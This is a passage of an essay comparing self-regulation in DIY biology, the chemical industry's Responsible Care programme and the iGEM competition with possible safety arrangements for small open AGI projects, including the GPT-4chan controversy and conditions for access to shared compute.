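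It did not change the business. Zayner told Zhang that the company discouraged customers from injecting its products but would keep selling them, because people who could not buy them openly would make them in secret. In March 2018, according to Xconomy's *No Self-Editing* (2018), The Odin still sold, for $20, the tool that Zayner had injected. By that September, Fortune (2018) was reporting on Zayner's experiments with frogs. At a 2019 conference, Zayner suggested that experimenters working with patients might consider countries with less oversight, as Mehlman and colleagues describe. In 2020, when scientists in a group called RaDVaC were also making their own vaccine, Zayner claimed to have made one at home, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *At-home biohacking using CRISPR to edit DNA?* (2023).

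Exclusion from a community laboratory would not have hurt Zayner much. It can stop a beginner who has nowhere else to work, but Zayner owned a supply company and organised a biohackers' conference. Synapse's *How to Genetically Engineer a Human in Your Garage* (2018) describes that conference as full of people acutely aware that stunts were giving them a bad name. One speaker talked about how he had injected himself on Facebook with an untested HIV therapy.

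Lawmakers and regulators reacted more firmly than the community did, so Burkett was right about the regulation. In 2019 California passed a law requiring warning labels on gene therapy kits. Regulators also investigated whether Zayner was practising medicine without a licence, which Zayner discussed in Genetic Literacy Project's *Talking CRISPR with controversial biohacker Josiah Zayner* (2019).

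### The herpes injection

On 4 February 2018, Aaron Traywick, chief executive of Ascendance Biomedical, injected his thigh with an experimental herpes treatment on stage at a biohacking conference in Austin, Texas, and live on Facebook. MIT Technology Review's *A biotech CEO explains why he injected himself* (2018) found no evidence that the company's treatments worked and little information about what was in them. Ascendance was nevertheless inviting the public to join a waiting list for 14 of them.

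This time the community was much less divided. The audience seemed sceptical even though it had come to hear about self-experimentation. Zayner wrote the same day that Ascendance was "gravely misleading people". A thread on the DIYbio mailing list was titled *Biohacker snake-oil fraudster Aaron Traywick*.

The most damaging disapproval of Traywick came from his own colleagues. Ascendance depended on biohackers who had created the treatment, and according to Zhang, it was not paying them. Gizmodo reported that those who ran Ascendance's Florida laboratory were angry about what they called Traywick's false claims and theatrics. Within a week of the injection, about half the team appeared on a livestream to denounce him. In a transcript published by diyhpl.us (2018), they complain that he took in money, gave everyone else the bare minimum, and locked them out of the laboratory. Williams adds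 in *Biohacker Injects DIY Herpes Vaccine on Facebook Live* that the treatment's developer, Andreas Stuermer, had left. Tristan Roberts, who had injected himself with the company's HIV treatment in October, was now calling Traywick a "scam artist".

The company fell apart. Traywick died a few months later in an accident that Fortune describes as unrelated to any treatment, so nobody can say whether he would have changed his behavior.

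Disapproval had far more effect on Traywick than on Zayner, probably because Traywick needed the people who disapproved of him. He had a bachelor's degree in interdisciplinary studies and could not make the treatments himself. Their quarrel with him was as much about pay and honesty as about safety, so the codes of ethics probably deserve little credit. Disapproval also did not deter everyone else, since days after the Austin injection a biohacker who shared laboratory space with Ascendance posted a video about a home-made gene therapy for lactose intolerance.

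### A duty to report

Mehlman and colleagues doubt that disapproval and banishment will deter a determined experimenter. They point out that no comparable pastime, such as amateur rocketry, drone flying or ham radio, relies entirely on self-regulation. They propose a duty to report, under which community groups would appoint people to watch blogs, social media and the news for worrying experiments, and would make clear that anyone who knows of one should report it. Laboratories could write into their membership agreements that serious concerns go to an outside authority such as the FBI. For now, reporting is left to individual conscience, because American courts are unlikely to punish someone who only knew about a harmful experiment and kept quiet.

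The proposal would have made no difference to the two injections, since both experimenters broadcast them publicly. It could help where a colleague sees something that outsiders can't. Ascendance's researchers, for example, knew what the company was preparing well before the public did. But someone who works alone has no colleagues, and Mehlman and colleagues worry most about experiments outside laboratories and established networks.

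A workable duty to report would also need a definition of a "rogue" experiment. Injecting yourself with home-made DNA may break no law, so an official who received the report might have no power to act. The duty could also drive people into hiding. Mehlman and colleagues defend self-governance largely because it keeps risky work where others can see it, and members who expect their friends to call the FBI will post less about what they are doing. Finally, the duty would be another ethical obligation with no penalty for breaking it. It would probably have the best chance in a laboratory that can make it a condition of membership.

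### What happened when the chemical industry tried it

Community biology is too small and too poorly measured to show statistically whether a code changes behaviour, but the American chemical industry is large enough and has enough data. In 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care. The programme required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside inspection. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

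King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions that the plants had reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Next, they estimated the emissions to be expected from a plant of a given size *s* in its particular industry and year:

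E\* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus E\*. King and Lenox combined these scores for each firm and compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

In the main model, members improved more slowly than non-members. They had also started out dirtier, which fits the suspicion that firms with poor records join such programmes to avoid scrutiny. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm. Members may also have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the programme's members were not responsible for much of the fall.

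Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this test too weak because few firms had joined or left during the period and the production data were unreliable. Their own study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for the fact that firms choose whether to join. If local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's pollution, which allows a fairer comparison. They found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to similar non-members, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

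The association later added outside verification and a system for disciplining laggards. Andrew King, a researcher on the original study, writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the changes seem to have helped.

Chemical companies are an imperfect parallel for hobbyists, because a company saves money by ignoring a code, while a hobbyist usually gains nothing by being careless. A small AGI project competing for attention, investors and the first human-level machine is more like the company in this respect, since it can gain by skipping a month of safety tests. But a pledge among small AI teams would lack the paid staff, thousands of meetings and signed annual reports from chief executives that Responsible Care had.

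### Outside pressure and developers' own motives

A code of ethics can work through sanctions or because people want to follow it. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, divides the ways of influencing AI developers similarly. Extrinsic measures, such as laws, institutional policies and financial incentives, put pressure on developers from outside, whether or not they care about safety. Intrinsic measures encourage developers to want safe designs. They include cultivating social norms, choosing messengers whom developers respect, framing the message in an appealing way, and stigmatizing harmful work.

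Baum argues that rules and people's attitudes toward them interact. Dog owners generally obey laws about cleaning up after their pets, even though these are rarely enforced, because most people already agree with them. A ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, because it would turn the act into a protest. Baum took these examples from outside AI because there was little research on AI developers themselves, so they serve better as warnings than as predictions. The warning about backfire seems relevant to people like Goertzel, who regard open and dispersed AGI as protection against capture by one faction. They could see a large company's demand for secrecy as an attempt at such capture.

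### GPT-4chan

The AI community has used stigma against an independent developer in at least one well-documented case. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had further trained GPT-J, an open model, on more than three years of posts from a message board notorious for racism and other abuse. He had then used bots running the model to write over 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days, without disclosing that they were bots. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, where anyone could download it.

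In The Gradient (2022), Andrey Kurenkov reconstructed what followed. Researchers objected within hours. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher called the project a prank and challenged his critics to name a concrete harm. He later wrote that AI ethics people were just angry that he had tricked them. The video became the fifth most viewed on his channel. One of his first critics, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, received a stream of transphobic messages, which Kilcher condemned.

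On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The statement said that Kilcher's "actions deserve censure" but conceded that the AI community had no shared norms for developing and releasing such models. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* complained of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher.

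The condemnation came too late to act as a safeguard. The bots had finished posting before most critics knew they existed, and the letter appeared eighteen days after the video. The criticism prompted Hugging Face's decision, which had more practical effect than the criticism itself. Kilcher had consulted Hugging Face before the release, but its tool for restricting access wasn't ready. An agreed procedure might therefore have achieved more than the outrage did.

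Kurenkov concluded that provocation was either the aim or an expected result. Criticism has little effect on someone who wants it, though he thought it could still inform everyone else. The criticism may have discouraged other developers from trying something similar, but people who quietly drop an idea can't be counted.

### Who would have to speak

The signatories worked at places such as Stanford, DeepMind, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. The list was impressive to much of the field, but it may have given Kilcher's followers, some of whom despised AI ethics researchers, a reason to take his side.

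More recent statements have the same limitation. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists the 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, that a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies had on 28 July 2026. Such a statement may influence the signatories' employers, but a team that exists because it distrusts those employers has little reason to feel bound by it.

Small AGI projects such as OpenBGI and Nous Research tend to make promises about ownership and access. These promises resemble the "open access" clause of 2011. They are sincere, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether a model is safe to release.

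A more useful code would include a promise that outsiders can check, such as publishing the results of named tests for dangerous abilities a fixed number of days before publishing the weights. The timing matters because nobody can recall open weights. Open projects have an advantage because people who already read one another's code could do the checking. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" of roughly this kind. A small team could keep such a promise if the tests were free and ran automatically, but it could also decline to make one.

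Other open developers, especially those whose models and tools the team uses, are best placed to ask it for restraint. They can make Burkett's argument that one reckless project will give governments a reason to restrict everybody. This argument appeals to the team's attachment to openness and doesn't require the team to trust Google. But a respected insider can still fail to persuade. Zayner heard the argument from Burkett more than a year before the injection and went ahead.

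Traywick's colleagues succeeded because they could take their skills elsewhere. Some AGI projects also depend on people who can withdraw their help. A decentralised training run needs strangers to lend it expensive chips, and if enough of them refused to join any run without a published safety plan, the organisers would have to write one. A team that rents its own machines is harder to influence, and the more of its programming it gives to AI agents, the fewer colleagues it has who might quit in protest.

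## Safety rules inside shared laboratories

A community laboratory can enforce its rules by denying members who break them the use of its freezers, centrifuges and benches, whereas someone who breaks a code of ethics risks other people's disapproval. The rules also apply before an experiment begins, when it is still easy to change.

### From joining to the first experiment

Anyone can take part in group projects at BioCurious, in Sunnyvale, California, for free. People who want to do their own research there must first become members, submit the project to a safety committee and pass a safety test, according to BioCurious' *FAQ's*. Passing requires a correct answer to every question. Members under 18 need a supervising adult who passes the same test and stays with them.

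Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) report in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that BioCurious required every member to complete its orientation, whatever their training. This is reasonable even for a community full of graduates, since an experienced biochemist still won't know where a particular laboratory keeps its biological waste.

BioCurious now operates "strictly" at biosafety level 1. Members may, for example, extract DNA or add genes to K12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They may not work with fruit flies, blood products or the viruses that infect bacteria. Some of these bans probably protect other members more than the public, because a virus that attacks bacteria is harmless to people but can ruin everybody else's cultures. Chemistry is off limits because the laboratory has no fume hood.

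Members need the committee's approval before they bring in any outside organism or sample. Jefferson and colleagues describe how, when someone proposed an organism that was not on the approved list, the committee could accept, change or reject the work. Under the code of conduct that Mehlman and colleagues reproduce, members must also tell the laboratory about every reagent before it arrives, nobody may inject substances or take samples from people, and genetically modified material must stay in the laboratory where it was made.

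Tom Burkett adapted BioCurious's manual for his Baltimore laboratory in 2012. The current version, *BUGSS Safety Manual* (Burkett and Wonilowicz, 2025), calls the official definition of biosafety level 1 "open to interpretation" and replaces it with more exact rules. Every microbe must have a documented source. Members need special permission to grow samples collected from nature, because a microbe that is harmless in small numbers can become dangerous once it multiplies. They may not use DNA from organisms on the federal list of dangerous agents, or engineer any animal. If the manual doesn't expressly permit something, members must ask before obtaining the material.

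Yet the Baltimore laboratory says of its members' work, "We do not want to review each experiment." It mainly controls the materials that members bring in. Any new chemical or organism needs the safety officer's written approval, and the laboratory hopes its inventory will eventually grow large enough to make such requests rare. This is less work for volunteers than BioCurious's review of every project, but it also gives them less chance to notice a worrying plan that uses only ordinary materials. The manual does forbid deliberate attempts to make organisms that cause disease in people.

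Most community laboratories stop at level 1, but this is a custom and a laboratory can depart from it. Mehlman and colleagues found that Counter Culture Labs in California allowed level 2 work. It was already building an area for such work by January 2015, according to HackerspaceWiki's *Counter Culture Labs*. The Baltimore laboratory considers level 2 requests case by case. Unlike BioCurious, it also lets members take organisms away if a staff member checks them out.

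### Why members comply

People who join a shared laboratory sign an agreement that the laboratory can end. SoundBio's *Membership Details & Code of Conduct* requires new members to sign the code, a cleaning policy and a liability waiver, and to start paying a monthly fee, before they get access. They must also complete safety training before doing any work. At MakeHaven, a community workshop, the biology room has a numeric lock, and only people with a safety badge get the door code. MakeHaven can change that code in a few minutes, without the whole community biology movement having to agree on an ethical principle.

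The threat works because the equipment is useful. BioCurious has an ultracentrifuge, a freezer that reaches −80°C and a machine that measures cells one at a time. A researcher's membership at SoundBio costs $55 a month, far less than buying such equipment. But simple work needs much less. Eireiner reports that the Canadian entrepreneur Kevin Chen set up a laboratory for $3,000, which would pay for roughly three to five years at SoundBio, depending on whether the figure is in Canadian or US dollars. The threat therefore works best on members with ambitious projects, whom the laboratory also most needs to supervise.

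Members also need each other to learn, so an expelled member would lose teachers as well as lab space. Jefferson and colleagues emphasise tacit knowledge, the skills that people pick up by watching and repeating and cannot easily learn from written instructions. One of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees thought it was hardly possible to succeed at DIY biology without being part of the community.

The laboratory also has its own reasons to enforce the rules. Baltimore tracks chemicals and organisms partly to keep its insurance, and it could lose its lease after a serious accident. A group that only publishes a code has much less to lose when a stranger ignores it.

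These rules are mostly about accidents, however. MakeHaven requires work to be legal and to follow its safety rules, but it declines to judge whether an experiment is ethical or good science. That restraint probably makes the rules easier to accept for people who came to a community workshop to escape institutions. But a lawful experiment with a harmless organism could pass even if its purpose was troubling.

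Sundaram argues in *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how much oversight the laboratories already provide. The laboratories' published rules support this, at least for people who work inside one. The rules are weaker evidence of how members behave when they are alone, since the Baltimore laboratory advises against working alone but does not forbid it.

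### The Biosafety Handbook

A new laboratory does not have to write its rules from scratch. In August 2019 the Baltimore laboratory hosted a three-day biosafety course for community biologists, which Dan Grushkin of Genspace and Todd Kuiken of iGEM had received funding to develop, according to BUGSS's *Checking Ourselves Before Wrecking Ourselves*. The following year a group of community biosafety leaders launched the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook* at the Global Community Bio Summit. The 260-page handbook was an online document that the community could keep updating.

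According to Mehlman and colleagues, the Handbook recommends that at least one person in a laboratory screen projects for biological, chemical and physical hazards, with help from a committee. For projects beyond its competence, the laboratory should also find outside advisers, such as a university safety officer or the safety committee of another community laboratory. If desperate patients write in hoping for a cheaper or better treatment, the Handbook advises laboratories to ignore them, decline with compassion or refer them to professionals.

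All of this is advice and becomes binding only when a laboratory adopts it. The preamble says that the Handbook is also for people working in homes and garages, but someone who works alone cannot form a committee.

More surprisingly, the Handbook gave no specific safety recommendations for newer gene-editing methods such as CRISPR, even though beginners could already buy a CRISPR kit online. It explained that the safety requirements were still unclear and that NIH and other regulators had published no guidelines for these methods. Community biologists could write their own house rules, but they relied on professionals to judge which work was dangerous, so they had nothing to adapt when the professionals had not yet done so.

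### Home laboratories and overworked organisers

A shared laboratory's rules do not apply in private homes, where some community biologists do at least part of their work. Eireiner's Canadian interviewees talked openly about home laboratories, and one had a fully working laboratory in a garage by 2010. Another, an organiser, said there might have been no need to start a shared laboratory if they had had a house big enough for a laboratory.

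Britain is different because genetic modification is lawful only on registered premises. A British amateur who dislikes a community laboratory's rules cannot legally do genetic modification at home instead. House rules are therefore strongest where the law already forbids doing the work at home, which complicates any claim that they substitute for law.

The people who run the laboratories are often exhausted. Between May 2020 and September 2022, Eireiner interviewed 23 community biologists, seven in Britain and eight each in Germany and Canada. British organisers usually had day jobs and spent their free time on events, equipment, volunteers and regulatory paperwork. Training was a particular burden because newcomers needed individual attention and few volunteers were qualified to give it.

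Some laboratories look active online but have stopped replying to messages, and long-time members call them "zombie spaces". Eireiner found dozens of unanswered messages from newcomers, including questions about induction sessions. The same neglect would be serious in a safety committee, because unanswered requests for approval would delay careful members and might lead impatient ones to go ahead without it.

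Money was the other constant worry. Rents rose, the pandemic reduced income from membership fees, and suitable rooms were scarce. A Manchester laboratory moved away from biology and one in Nottingham appears to have shut down. By 2022 only two British community laboratories, in Cambridge and London, were officially registered for genetic modification. The interviews took place during the pandemic, so they may make the movement look more fragile than it normally is. But closures also happened outside Britain. DIYbio's *Biotech Without Borders* now describes the New York laboratory of that name, which volunteers had run since 2017, in the past tense.

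Start-ups usually pay shared laboratories more than hobbyists do, which helps to cover the rent. A safety committee could therefore find it awkward to reject a project from a start-up whose payments keep the laboratory open. German groups avoided many of the costs of a shared laboratory by organising online and meeting in parks and pubs, and they came through the pandemic comparatively well. But an online forum cannot enforce safety rules by taking away someone's bench space.

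### Who can refuse a project

A safety committee also needs clear authority, and informal groups tend to be vague about who has it. The Open Insulin Project began at Counter Culture Labs and worked without a formal hierarchy until 2021. Volunteers chose their own tasks, and those who did the most gained influence. In practice, a handful of people made nearly all the important decisions. The scientist who led the laboratory work worried that others deferred to him because of his doctorate and that nobody challenged him.

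The openness caused trouble as the group grew. One volunteer used fake credentials to give the group legal advice and tried to file financial paperwork illegally. In 2021 Open Insulin adopted bylaws and created a board and a voting membership. To become voting members, volunteers had to contribute five hours a week, find a colleague to vouch for them and win the board's approval. The new board was made up entirely of highly educated white men, although women had informally led parts of the project. The formal rules made it easier to see who held power but did not spread it much more widely.

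Although none of these problems was a laboratory accident, they matter for safety because a review means little unless a particular person can say no and the project's most influential member has to accept that decision. A small AGI project that grew out of an online chat group could easily have the same problem.

### Shared computers

The nearest counterpart to a community laboratory is a computer that a team uses but does not own. Universities usually give accounts on their clusters to people affiliated with them, and a staff member is often responsible for the project. Public programmes such as ACCESS, which the US National Science Foundation funds, offer time on academic supercomputers to researchers who describe their planned work. Teams without university backing are often ineligible, so these programmes exclude many people working on independent AGI projects.

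The terms of use for academic computers generally require users to obey the law, protect their passwords and keep to the approved project. These terms protect the machine and the public money behind it, but they rarely limit a trained model's capabilities or require safety tests before it is published. The project description may be more useful, because it lets the operator ask about dangers before granting computing time.

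Independent developers can get access to sponsored hardware. Volunteers from EleutherAI, an online research group, trained GPT-J on chips that Google lent them free through its TPU Research Cloud. Google expected recipients to share their work publicly, which is almost the opposite of BioCurious's rule that modified material must stay inside the lab. Kilcher later turned GPT-J into GPT-4chan. Google could have refused to lend the chips, but once the weights were public, it had no control over what he did with them.

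Hackerspaces would be a better social fit for small AGI projects because they already attract independent programmers. But a club with a few graphics cards has little computing power to withhold from members, and MakeHaven's refusal to judge the ethics of its members' work suggests that such a club might decline to supervise AI research.

Decentralised training networks have much more computing power to offer. Their coordinators decide what model to train, so they could demand a safety plan before accepting a run. But so far the coordinators have often been the developers themselves. The organisers of Covenant-72B were training their own model, and Nous used its Psyche network to train Hermes 4.3. In those cases the team would be reviewing its own project, whereas BioCurious has other members who can review a project. If a network opens itself to outside projects and lets blockchain contracts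 run the process, somebody will have to write the power to refuse projects into the contracts beforehand.

### A substitute for biosafety level 1

Biosafety levels let a volunteer look up an organism and see roughly what precautions it needs. AI developers have no equally settled scale that a small cluster could borrow. An operator could still translate most of the laboratory rules into conditions of access:

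| Laboratory rule | Condition on a shared computer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms come from an approved list | Projects start from open models with published safety tests | Further training can change what a listed model does |
| Members announce reagents in advance | Teams declare their training data and the tools an agent can use | A large dataset is hard to inspect |
| Work stays at level 1 | Agents run offline, and a person approves purchases or changes to the agent's own code | Many useful agents need the internet |
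| Nobody injects people | Teams do not test agents on people who have not agreed | Strangers online may not know they are part of a test |
| Modified material stays inside | Weights stay on the machine until a reviewer sees the test results | The team may be committed to immediate publication |

Limits on network access would be the easiest to enforce, because the operator controls the connection much as a laboratory controls its door. Limits on autonomy, meaning how much an agent may do without a person's approval, need closer supervision. An agent can take thousands of small steps in a day, and a volunteer who must approve each one will soon stop reading them.

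Safety reviews are harder to time for AI projects than for biology. A laboratory knows what E. coli K12 is before the member opens the tube, but a developer may not know what a model can do until training is well under way, so one approval at the start would not be enough. The operator would need to test the model during the run and again before release, which takes staff that community laboratories could rarely afford. Automatic tests would help if someone else maintained them.

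Whether a network can keep participants from taking the model's weights depends on how it divides the work. In a run like Covenant-72B, where each participant trains the model alone between updates, a participant has a working copy and could keep it. Pluralis-8B gave each participant only a slice, so no single contributor could take the whole model. The same design could let a project hold back a release until somebody had reviewed it. A team that believes in open weights would accept a short delay with a published deadline much more easily than a permanent restriction.

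### When a team can use its own machines

A cluster's rules matter only to a team that would find it expensive to go elsewhere. Free computing for a training run the size of Covenant-72B would be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a team would have good reason to spend a month answering a committee's questions to get it. Turning a finished model into a chat assistant is so much cheaper that many teams would skip the committee and rent chips from a commercial cloud, which might check their identity but would be unlikely to review their research plan. Someone who runs an agent such as Hermes on their own computer needs nobody's permission.

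An operator of shared computers could give teams more reason to stay by offering things that are hard to buy, such as access to experienced engineers, free safety testing and colleagues who share their belief in openness. Community laboratories keep members partly in this way. But apprenticeship is less valuable in AI than in biology, because programmers can learn a great deal from public code and AI models. The operator would have the most influence over small teams that train large models from scratch, but few small teams do this.

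## How iGEM reviews projects

The iGEM competition can only refuse to let a team compete, because it doesn't own the laboratories its teams use and can't keep anyone out of them. That is a serious threat to students who have spent most of a year on a project, and iGEM uses it to make them describe their plans and ask permission for unusual work while they can still change the project.

The 2026 final ran in Paris from 13 to 16 November and drew more than 430 teams, according to *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row* (Imtiaz, 2026). Salisbury, in *Synthetic Biology's Global Competition Crowns Winners*, puts the number of students at 5,000. The Hoover Institution counted 4,600 students from nearly 50 countries the year before.

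### From the first plan to the final

Teams usually choose and design a project in the spring, do the laboratory work over the summer and write it up in the autumn (Daumiller, de Ancos Jimeno and colleagues, *Meeting report*, 2025). The safety review follows the same calendar.

iGEM sorts work into three grades. It bans some activities outright, examines others closely, and applies lighter checks to standard laboratory organisms and parts. (A part is a stretch of DNA with a known function, which teams combine rather like electronic components.) The standard ones appear on iGEM's White List, and a team can use anything on it without asking.

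An iGEM team must ask about any organism that is not on iGEM's White List, even an obscure one that nobody at iGEM has heard of. The US select agent programme works the other way, requiring scientists to get permission only for organisms on a federal list of dangerous agents.

iGEM's *Safety Form* bars teams from using organisms from Risk Groups 3 or 4, the two most dangerous of four classes, or parts taken from Risk Group 4 organisms. Teams also may not release a modified organism outside the laboratory or test their product on people, including themselves. These rules are from a copy that the team ZJU-China circulated to its 2026 members, and the copy may carry over some wording from the previous year. iGEM's *White List* (2019) had the same limits on organisms and parts, and also banned human and primate cell lines that might contain pathogens.

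The 2026 copy also lists six kinds of work that need permission in advance:

- working with animals, which for iGEM means vertebrates and some invertebrates, such as octopuses and bees
- taking a product of a modified organism out of the laboratory
- experimenting on human samples, such as blood or DNA
- using parts or organisms from anyone other than a trusted supplier
- making a gene drive, which causes a gene to spread through a population unusually fast
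- increasing the risks from antimicrobial resistance

To get permission for an organism, part or activity, a team sends iGEM a request called a check-in. Any team member can send one, and a team can send as many as it likes. In *Check In* (2019), iGEM promised most teams an answer within a few days and told those who had heard nothing after a week to write again. A team could not start the work it had asked about until the committee had approved it by email. This is quick compared with some community laboratories, where Eireiner found unanswered messages, and speed matters because students have only one summer.

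Every team must also complete the safety form, whether or not it needs special permission. The 2026 version has about thirty questions. Students upload photographs of the laboratory, give its biosafety level, and list their organisms, experiments and hazardous chemicals. They declare any AI tools they are using, from language models to protein design software, and describe the risks they foresee from these tools. Students must also imagine the project as a finished product, explain who would use it and where, and report whether its organisms could spread by themselves. Finally, they state whether anyone on the team has discussed how the project might harm people, crops, the environment or security.

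Teams submit the form twice. In 2021, the first version was due on 25 June and the final one on 1 October, according to iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021). iGEM encouraged students to fill in the form themselves, but an instructor or the team's principal investigator, usually a university scientist, had to sign the final version. Reviewers can object to the first version before most of the laboratory work is done, then use the final version to see how the project has changed.

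Certified biosafety professionals read the forms and look for hazards the students missed. iGEM also screens the genetic parts that teams use, and its reviewers and judges read the website where each team records its methods and results. At the final, members of the safety committee deal with problems the judges flagged and decide on discipline, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada, whose staff take part. A team that leaves something off its form may still get caught, though perhaps only after finishing the experiment.

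iGEM's ban on release is strict. iGEM's *Do not Release* (2021) counted putting an engineered organism on your own skin as release. It also required a team to get permission before its product left the laboratory or touched any person, even if the team wanted to show the product at the final. Jo Zayner's livestreamed injection would have broken iGEM's rules in several ways.

Under iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019), a team that breaks the rules can lose its awards or its place in the competition. iGEM can also report the team to its university. Good safety work counts towards medals, and there is a special prize for it. Entry also brings material benefits. In 2026, the DNA company IDT offered each registered team free DNA worth up to $3,800.

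iGEM told teams in *Responsibility* (2017), however, that approving their forms only gave them permission to take part. It could not certify that a project was completely safe or that it complied with the rules of the team's university. iGEM relies on universities for day-to-day supervision. Some community laboratories have no review committee, and iGEM (2018) expected their teams to consult national and international policies and the experts it listed, so these teams have more to work out for themselves with less supervision.

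### The gene drive that iGEM missed

A gene normally has about an even chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises those odds, so a gene can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the organism. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry disease, but an escaped organism could alter an ecosystem across several countries.

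In 2016, students at the University of Minnesota tried to build a gene drive in yeast and designed a second system to reverse the drive's changes. *iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) reports that the students got some components working but never made a functional drive. They had thought about the environmental and ethical problems and discussed them openly. Even so, iGEM considers the project a near miss, because its safety committee found out about the gene drive only when the students arrived to present it.

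The students hadn't hidden anything. They had filled in the general safety form in June, and a certified professional had read it without raising a concern. The project used no pathogens, invasive species or listed dangerous agents, and nothing else that would have triggered iGEM's closer checks. The university's biosafety office did not require gene drives to be reported and did not know about the project. Both sets of reviewers were looking for dangerous organisms, so the second layer of review added almost nothing.

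iGEM had seen the technology coming. Its safety experts had discussed gene drives at their annual meeting in September 2015, but they assumed they had several years to write a policy. A key paper demonstrating the idea in yeast appeared only 11 months before the students presented their version.

Committee members drafted a policy during that year's final, in October 2016. Leading gene drive researchers reviewed it, and iGEM adopted it within days and published it the following February. The committee could work this quickly because its members had already discussed the subject and knew whom to call. PBS reported that Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive researcher at MIT, thought the student project was not dangerous but recommended that undergraduates talk to someone like him before trying such work again.

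iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2017) barred gene drives unless the committee granted a special exception. To get an exception, a team has to show that the work is safe and adopt published laboratory safeguards. The students and their faculty adviser must also join a call with a scientist who has built gene drives and a current or former regulator who understands them. Millett and colleagues call this a "no, but" policy.

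iGEM had trouble defining a gene drive. It wanted a definition based on what the technology does, because a list of techniques would soon become outdated. Three teams reported gene drive work in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee decided that none of the six was making one. Some were editing cells that could not pass the change on to offspring. iGEM then added explicit exclusions, and by early 2022 no team had declared a gene drive under the revised definition.

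These figures don't measure how many dangerous projects the policy stopped. Millett and colleagues think the extra paperwork and the attention iGEM's training gives to the subject may have discouraged teams. Deterring a few students from a risky topic might be a success, but a team could also go ahead without declaring its work. Each year some teams don't know or don't follow the safety rules, so iGEM checks websites and project descriptions as well as declarations.

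An AI contest would have less time than iGEM did to respond to new methods. A programmer can copy a method from a public code repository on the day it appears, without waiting for DNA to arrive or yeast to grow. Annual policy reviews would be too slow on their own, so organisers would also need to be able to issue temporary rules mid-season.

### The cockroach fungus

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) describes a 2018 team from Shenzhen, China, that worked on a fungus that infects cockroaches. The students wanted to control the pests by making the fungus better at overcoming their defences. Someone could try the same general approach on an organism that infects people or crops.

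The team had considered accidents and designed a genetic "kill switch" to limit the fungus's spread in the environment, but it did not address misuse. iGEM classed the project as another near miss and in 2019 added policies on gain-of-function work. By that year's competition, teams had to check in about any activity, as well as any organism or part, that was not on the White List.

Both cases pushed iGEM towards reviewing what a project does, not only what it is made of. This distinction would matter in AI too, because an open model that looks harmless can behave quite differently after further training or once it has tools.

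When Greene and colleagues later showed the fungus project to experienced reviewers, they rated its risk at an average of only 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and none of them would have stopped it. iGEM may have overreacted, or the reviewers may have underestimated the danger. Both may also have been right, since the project could have been fairly safe in itself while exposing a type of misuse that iGEM's forms were failing to catch. Nobody has an independent measure of the true risk that could settle this.

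### When experts review the same project

The fungus was one of four real iGEM projects in the study. Another team had proposed using insects to carry a virus that protects crops against bacteria. A third was expanding the genetic code so that cells could build new kinds of protein, and a fourth was engineering bacteria to make psilocybin, the psychoactive drug found in some mushrooms. Greene and colleagues chose projects that had already raised some concern and that they expected people to judge differently.

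Between July and November 2021, 18 experts and 49 students reviewed up to four projects each. Eight to 11 experts reviewed each project. Reviewers read a packet based on the team's own safety form, answered questions about possible harms and benefits, and then rated the danger of misuse from 1 to 5. They also decided which of eight measures to recommend, such as more training, tighter security, changes to the experiment or stopping the project.

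The experts' ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five grades, so someone who sent one of those projects to a single expert could have received almost any grade. The experts' ratings were as scattered as the students', although the experts had far more training and experience. When asked what share of today's synthetic biology could be dangerous if misused, the experts gave answers from 3 to 100 percent.

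They also disagreed about what to do. Two experts looking at the same project agreed, on average, on about five of the eight measures. They mostly agreed that teams should not have to stop or redesign their work. On the other six measures they agreed 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

A committee should do better than one person, because its members can pool what they know. But it also matters who happens to be on it. Two of the eight experts who considered the question wanted to stop the insect project. If a quarter of all qualified reviewers share that view, the chance that a random panel of five contains none of them is

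(1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24%

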